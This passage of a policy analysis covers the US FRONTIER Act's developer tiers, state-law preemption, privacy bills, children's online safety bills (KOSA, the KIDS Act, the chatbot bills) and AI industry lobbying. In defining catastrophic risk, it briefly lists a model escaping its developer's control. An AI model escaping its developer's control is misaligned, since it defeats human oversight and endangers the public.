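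The sponsors rewrote it in seven weeks and introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
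| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Retain a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

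A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Only certain kinds of contribution count, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. Fines for breaking the main duties reach $1 million per violation per day.

The bill would give the government more power to stop a model than OpenAI's blueprint would. If the secretary of commerce finds an imminent catastrophic risk, he can suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal requires a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing and go to court.

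The bill is weaker than the blueprint on whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the bill gives them no way to report violations. The June draft included whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The new bill may lack them because it kept only the parts of the draft that concern the Commerce Department.

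The summary says a Commerce Department official could raise the computing threshold by regulation but mentions no power to lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would probably have to change the law to cover them.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Section 9(b) of the July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and control over their own purchases. So most of the state laws that companies complain about, including those on chatbots for children, would stay in force.

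The bill's effect on existing frontier laws is less clear. The word "new" suggests that they would survive, but Trahan's office writes that the clause is aimed at statutes like those of California, New York and Illinois. Timing is also a problem because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the licensing rules for outside verifiers. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready.

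The narrower preemption won over some critics. Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to *What They're Saying*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The release quotes people from nine organizations, mostly think tanks and AI safety groups. None is an AI developer or a technology trade group. TechNet welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" but did not endorse the bill or, this time, mention state laws. The sponsors would surely have quoted OpenAI or TechNet if either had given them an endorsement, though the lack of one is only weak evidence of opposition.

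On November 19 Trahan released a new summary that changed the clause to set a federal minimum and allow more protective state laws. She has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast, and the clause's effect will depend largely on how the text defines "more protective." For example, if Illinois requires a broader audit and the federal law a more frequent one, someone has to decide which protects people more.

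A federal floor would deny OpenAI most of what it asked for in June, when it wanted Congress to override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI could still tolerate one if states keep copying each other's laws, and Lehane wrote in July that "State laws will not all be identical". But neither OpenAI's blueprint nor his July article accepts a floor. CCIA had not committed itself either ten days after Trahan's change, when Broadband Breakfast listed whether the group would accept a floor as a question to watch.

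The change makes Democrats more likely to support the bill, but they may prefer to write their own. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, their own AI framework would probably become the main basis for legislation.

### Lobbying and election money

AI companies mostly left the lobbying in the moratorium fight to trade associations, including the Chamber of Commerce, Bloomberg Government reported. OpenAI has since become more visible. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders the week it released the blueprint, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

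Some of the people behind these companies also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the AI search company Perplexity. An affiliated group, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal framework in November 2025, the same month House leaders tried to put preemption in the defense bill.

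Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, his state's frontier AI law. Seven months later, OpenAI named the RAISE Act as part of the foundation for a federal law. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed a narrower version than the legislature first passed, which may partly explain why OpenAI and Leading the Future treated it differently. Brockman's donations to Leading the Future are also his own, not OpenAI's. Still, a state legislator who hears OpenAI praise "reverse federalism" has reason to wonder whether writing such a law will bring a well-funded campaign against her.

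Public First, founded by the former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026, so AI companies and their executives are funding both sides of the debate over state laws.

A super PAC can back candidates who were going to win anyway, so its win rate is weak evidence of its influence. The defeat of a front-runner it spent heavily against would be better evidence, although local issues or other donors might also explain the loss. Legislators may also drop AI bills to avoid becoming targets, and that influence might never appear in election results.

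## Privacy and children's safety: agreement on overriding the states, disagreement on the rules

OpenAI's offer to Congress concerns frontier models. The trade groups also want national rules on privacy and children's safety, but they agree much less on what those rules should be.

### A national privacy law

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities* includes a federal privacy law based on Virginia's, with "strong preemption" of state laws. Under that model, people can see, correct and delete the data a company holds about them. They can also opt out of the sale of their data and of some automated profiling, but companies can sell the data of anyone who doesn't opt out.

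The Chamber opposes "overly strict" limits on collection, which probably include Maryland's limit on sensitive data. If Congress adopted the Virginia model and barred states from going further, Marylanders would lose that limit. People in the roughly half of states that have no comprehensive privacy law would gain rights under it.

The Chamber wants only the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to enforce the law. It opposes giving individuals a right to sue (a "private right of action"), saying such suits are prone to abuse. The drawback is that someone whose data a company has misused would depend on an official to take up the case.

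The SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026, is close to what the Chamber wants. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), it would let people delete and correct their data and opt out of certain targeted advertising, and give them some protection when companies use automated systems to make decisions about them. It would also prevent states from setting stricter rules. Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reports that Hawaii's consumer protection office opposes the bill because the state could no longer pass stronger laws as new technologies appear. At a House hearing in June, the head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses were struggling with differing state requirements. Critics replied that the bill would weaken stronger state laws and favor large technology companies, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash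 over AI and data* (2026).

Of the four trade groups, only the Chamber has clearly endorsed the bill. TechNet campaigns for a single federal privacy law, but like CCIA and NetChoice, it does not seem to have taken a public position on this bill. In July the bill was stuck in committee with no timetable, and neither party in the Senate was treating comprehensive privacy as an immediate priority, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026).

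### The split over children's safety

The 1998 children's privacy law, COPPA, requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. It covers only services directed at children and services whose operators actually know they have child users. This gap gives a company with users of all ages a reason not to find out how old they are, as Brookings' *Congress should make children's privacy the on-ramp to a national privacy law* (2026) describes.

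COPPA 2.0 would extend the existing children's privacy law to teenagers and make it harder for companies to defend themselves by saying they didn't know a user's age. The version the Senate passed in March 2026 also covers companies when a court could fairly infer from the circumstances that they knew a user's age. The House version at that time kept the "actual knowledge" test for smaller companies but set a stricter one for large platforms, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026).

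The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) is more about harm than data. The Senate and the House have different bills under that name. The Senate bill places a duty of care on platforms, which means they must take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to minors, including eating disorders and depression. The House bill requires only "reasonable policies" on a narrower set of harms, such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs.

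In March the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told a House committee that it "substantively" supported the House versions of KOSA and COPPA 2.0. It called a single national standard "critically important". Under the bills, state attorneys general could still sue to enforce the federal rules, which the Chamber welcomed, but states could not pass stricter ones.

NetChoice opposes both the Senate and House versions of KOSA. It calls the Senate's approach a "disastrous censorship regime". It regards the House's work as a real attempt to improve on that, but argues that any law treating legal speech as inherently harmful will fail under the First Amendment.

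A platform with a duty to prevent eating disorders, for example, has to decide which posts might contribute to one. A post about recovering from anorexia can look a lot like one that encourages it, and a platform that fears a lawsuit may hide both. The law would then have suppressed lawful speech without any official ordering a post removed. NetChoice says such laws interfere with platforms' right to decide how they present information and minors' right to seek it out. For the first right, NetChoice (2026) cites *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case, as establishing that ranking and filtering are protected editorial activities. *Moody* doesn't settle the matter, because the court sent the cases back to lower courts and left open how it would treat feeds that respond only to users' behavior.

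Supporters of KOSA reply that a duty of care governs product design. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) describes the duty as covering harms from features such as endless scroll and algorithmic recommendations. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, rejects this argument, saying the government can go after people who use a service to cause harm but cannot redesign the places people use for speech.

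The reply works well for endless scroll, because a limit on it applies whatever the posts are about. It works less well for recommendations, because a platform can't steer a teenager away from posts that encourage eating disorders without judging their content. Congress could reduce the legal risk by listing the features it wants to restrict, but companies could then invent new ones the law doesn't cover.

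NetChoice has had mixed results challenging state laws in court. In 2025 a federal court blocked Arkansas's law requiring age checks for social media because it was vague and violated the First Amendment. The state has appealed. Brookings reports that in March 2026, in NetChoice's case against California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, the Ninth Circuit let the law's age-estimation requirement take effect. The court kept blocking four restrictions on the use of data and a ban on manipulative design, because they were probably too vague to enforce. A legislature can fix vagueness with more precise wording, so that part of the ruling limits design regulation less than a finding that the rules violated free speech would have. KOSA could still face the same objection, since "reasonable" steps against depression are hard to define precisely.

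The Supreme Court has also upheld a Texas law, challenged by a different group, that requires age checks on sites with material that is obscene for minors. That ruling helps states restrict pornography, but it is much less relevant to a duty that covers ordinary posts.

### Preemption in the KIDS Act

The House Energy and Commerce Committee combined twelve bills, including its version of KOSA, into the KIDS Act and approved it in March 2026 with only Republican votes. Democrats objected that the act would override too many state laws without setting a strong enough federal standard.

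On May 26 the attorneys general of 42 states, the District of Columbia and the Northern Mariana Islands made a similar objection. They warned that the bill would broadly preempt state laws on social media harms, obscenity, gaming platforms and AI chatbots (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, *Tennessee Attorney General Skrmetti Joins Coalition Opposing KIDS Act*, 2026). They preferred the Senate's KOSA because it included a duty of care and would let states enforce stronger protections. Attorneys general have an interest in keeping their own powers, and many were already investigating or suing companies such as Meta and TikTok. But the coalition included both parties and most states, so the letter is hard to dismiss as partisan.

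In late June the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, agreed on a new text. It made the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, instead of a maximum, and added privacy protections for minors and a federal registry of data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. Pallone said states could even pass their own duty of care, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026).

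NetChoice complained that the revised text "fails to meaningfully preempt" state rules and would leave platforms facing differing state enforcement on top of new federal duties. The complaint is fair on its own terms, since a federal minimum that states can exceed removes few state laws.

The House passed the bill on June 29 by 267 votes to 117, under a fast-track procedure that needs two-thirds of those voting, or 256 votes in this case. Republicans don't have 256 seats, and Democrats had opposed the earlier text partly over preemption, so the bill probably couldn't have passed this way with a ceiling on state rules. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, still voted no and cited the attorneys general. Their letter, however, had been about the earlier text.

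### The Senate committee's vote in August

The Senate Commerce Committee took up its own bills on August 5. They included the Senate's KOSA and two bills on minors' use of AI chatbots:

- The CHATBOT Act would require a parent's consent before a teenager could open an account, and would make companies offer family accounts through which parents can oversee their children's use.
- The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors on chatbots and limit how long a chatbot can remember what a minor has told it, by default to 30 days.

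CCIA opposed all three bills. Its *Senate Commerce Committee to Markup Several Bills Aimed at Online Safety* (2026) says they would replace parents' discretion with federal mandates and rely on vague standards that restrict lawful speech. The argument about parents is weak against the CHATBOT Act, which would give many parents more control than they have now. CCIA is also concerned that companies would have to collect more sensitive information. This is more convincing, because a company that must treat teenagers differently needs some way of knowing which users are teenagers.

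In a milder letter to the committee, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said a comprehensive privacy law such as the SECURE Data Act would also be the strongest way to protect children. It asked for clear and objective duties, enforcement by public agencies instead of private lawsuits, and one national standard. It did not repeat its March endorsement of KOSA, which is understandable given how much the Senate's bill differs from the House's.

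The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA, both chatbot bills and a bill to study AI toys by voice vote, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. It also voted 15 to 13 for a fifth bill, the SCREEN Act on age checks for pornography sites, but that bill needs another vote because too few senators were there in person.

| | KIDS Act, as passed by the House | KOSA in the Senate |
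|---|---|---|
| Main duty on platforms | "Reasonable policies" on certain harms | Duty of care to prevent and mitigate certain harms |
| Examples of harms | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation, sale of drugs and alcohol | Suicide, eating disorders, sexual exploitation, bullying, addictive design |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force, in the version the attorneys general backed in May |
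| Furthest point reached | Passed the House, June 29 | Approved in committee, August 5 |

Neither bill gives the Chamber the single national standard it asked for. NetChoice opposes both bills, and CCIA opposes the Senate's.

KOSA has since stalled. Before the midterm elections, Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who wrote it with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Members of both chambers call the duty of care a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026).

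### The June talks

In June 2026 the White House tried to win votes for AI preemption by offering to support children's safety bills. It negotiated with Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium a year earlier. She had said then that Congress couldn't block state laws until it passed measures like KOSA and an online privacy framework, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

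The proposed package had four main parts:

- preemption of some state AI laws, for three years according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*
- the Senate's version of KOSA, with the duty of care
- the NO FAKES Act, which deals with digital replicas
- age verification, through a bill called the App Store Accountability Act, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*

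The White House met with conservative and anti-abuse groups about the plan, and separately with industry representatives, reportedly including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, Blackburn's office promised that the deal would not override every state law on AI or children's safety.

The talks soon ran into trouble. Axios reported that White House officials disagreed about how much state law to override, and that children's safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding any. The House then passed the KIDS Act without the duty of care or AI preemption. On July 20 Trump met Blackburn and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, but did not give the package his final endorsement. Two weeks later the committee approved KOSA as a separate bill.

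The talks have not produced a law. By November, some senators were trying to pass other children's measures through the annual defense bill. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reports that a proposed amendment to the Senate's version would make it easier for victims of online child sexual exploitation to sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. The Chamber asked the Commerce Committee in August to avoid private lawsuits, but the defense bill could allow more of them.

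### One bill or several?

The main argument for a package is that AI preemption can't pass alone. After the 2025 moratorium failed, LawAI, a legal research group, argued that any new moratorium would probably need substantive federal AI policy alongside it. KOSA looks like a good bill to pair with preemption because it has 75 Senate cosponsors, more than the 60 votes most contested bills need. But those senators agreed to cosponsor only KOSA. Blumenthal has rejected linking it to AI preemption, and other cosponsors might join him in opposing a package.

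With a single bill, Congress could also decide once which state laws survive, rather than pass separate bills that undo one another. A state law on chatbots for teenagers can be an AI law, a privacy law and a child safety law at once. The KIDS Act would let states keep stricter chatbot rules, but a separate AI preemption act could then remove them. Brookings similarly argues for including children's privacy in a privacy law for everyone, because the same profiling and data sales affect adults, although it accepts that a children's bill may have to come first.

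ITIF, the technology policy think tank, wants separate bills. It supports AI preemption and thinks removing the 2025 moratorium was a mistake, but its *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026) warns that pairing the subjects "could sabotage the ongoing debate" on each. Some supporters of free markets also think the deal gives up too much. Loesel (2026), in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, describes it as trading free expression online for free markets.

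A package can lose votes as well as gain them. A senator who wants AI preemption but considers KOSA censorship has a reason to vote no, and so does one who wants KOSA but would keep state AI laws. Events since June mostly support ITIF's position. The House passed a children's bill without AI preemption, and the Senate committee approved KOSA separately and did not take up the combined package. But KOSA still hasn't passed the full Senate as a separate bill, and AI preemption has failed in Congress whenever its supporters have tried it without a matching set of federal protections. The package therefore helps supporters of preemption more than supporters of children's safety, who can already get majorities without it.

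For NetChoice and CCIA, the trade would have meant accepting a version of KOSA that they oppose. Neither OpenAI nor any of the four trade groups appears to have publicly asked for a single bill on AI, privacy and children's safety. The Chamber lists AI and privacy as separate requests. Its August letter combines privacy with children's safety but leaves out AI preemption. Even the June package covered only AI and children's safety, with no comprehensive privacy law.

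### What would AI preemption spare?

TechNet has tried to reassure people who fear that AI preemption would leave children unprotected. It says "well-structured" preemption would not limit states' ability to pass or enforce laws on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, including laws against discrimination.

TechNet's assurance covers only what an AI bill would do, so it is consistent with TechNet's own request that Congress override state privacy laws in a different bill. But a state legislator who accepted the assurance could see her privacy law survive the AI bill and then be overridden by a national privacy act. If Congress also adopted the Chamber's proposals on children's safety, she could lose her stricter rules there too. TechNet isn't responsible for those proposals, but its statement is misleading if she takes it as a description of everything the industry wants.

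The assurance also depends on how Congress classifies laws that fit more than one category. Colorado's original AI Act was both an AI law and an anti-discrimination law, and the Chamber used it as a leading example of state rules Congress should displace. A law that stops chatbots from encouraging teenagers to harm themselves is both an AI law and a child safety law. An AI preemption bill could fulfill TechNet's promise by expressly protecting such laws, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did for laws protecting minors. If it protected only general laws that don't single out AI, many of the new state chatbot laws could be preempted.
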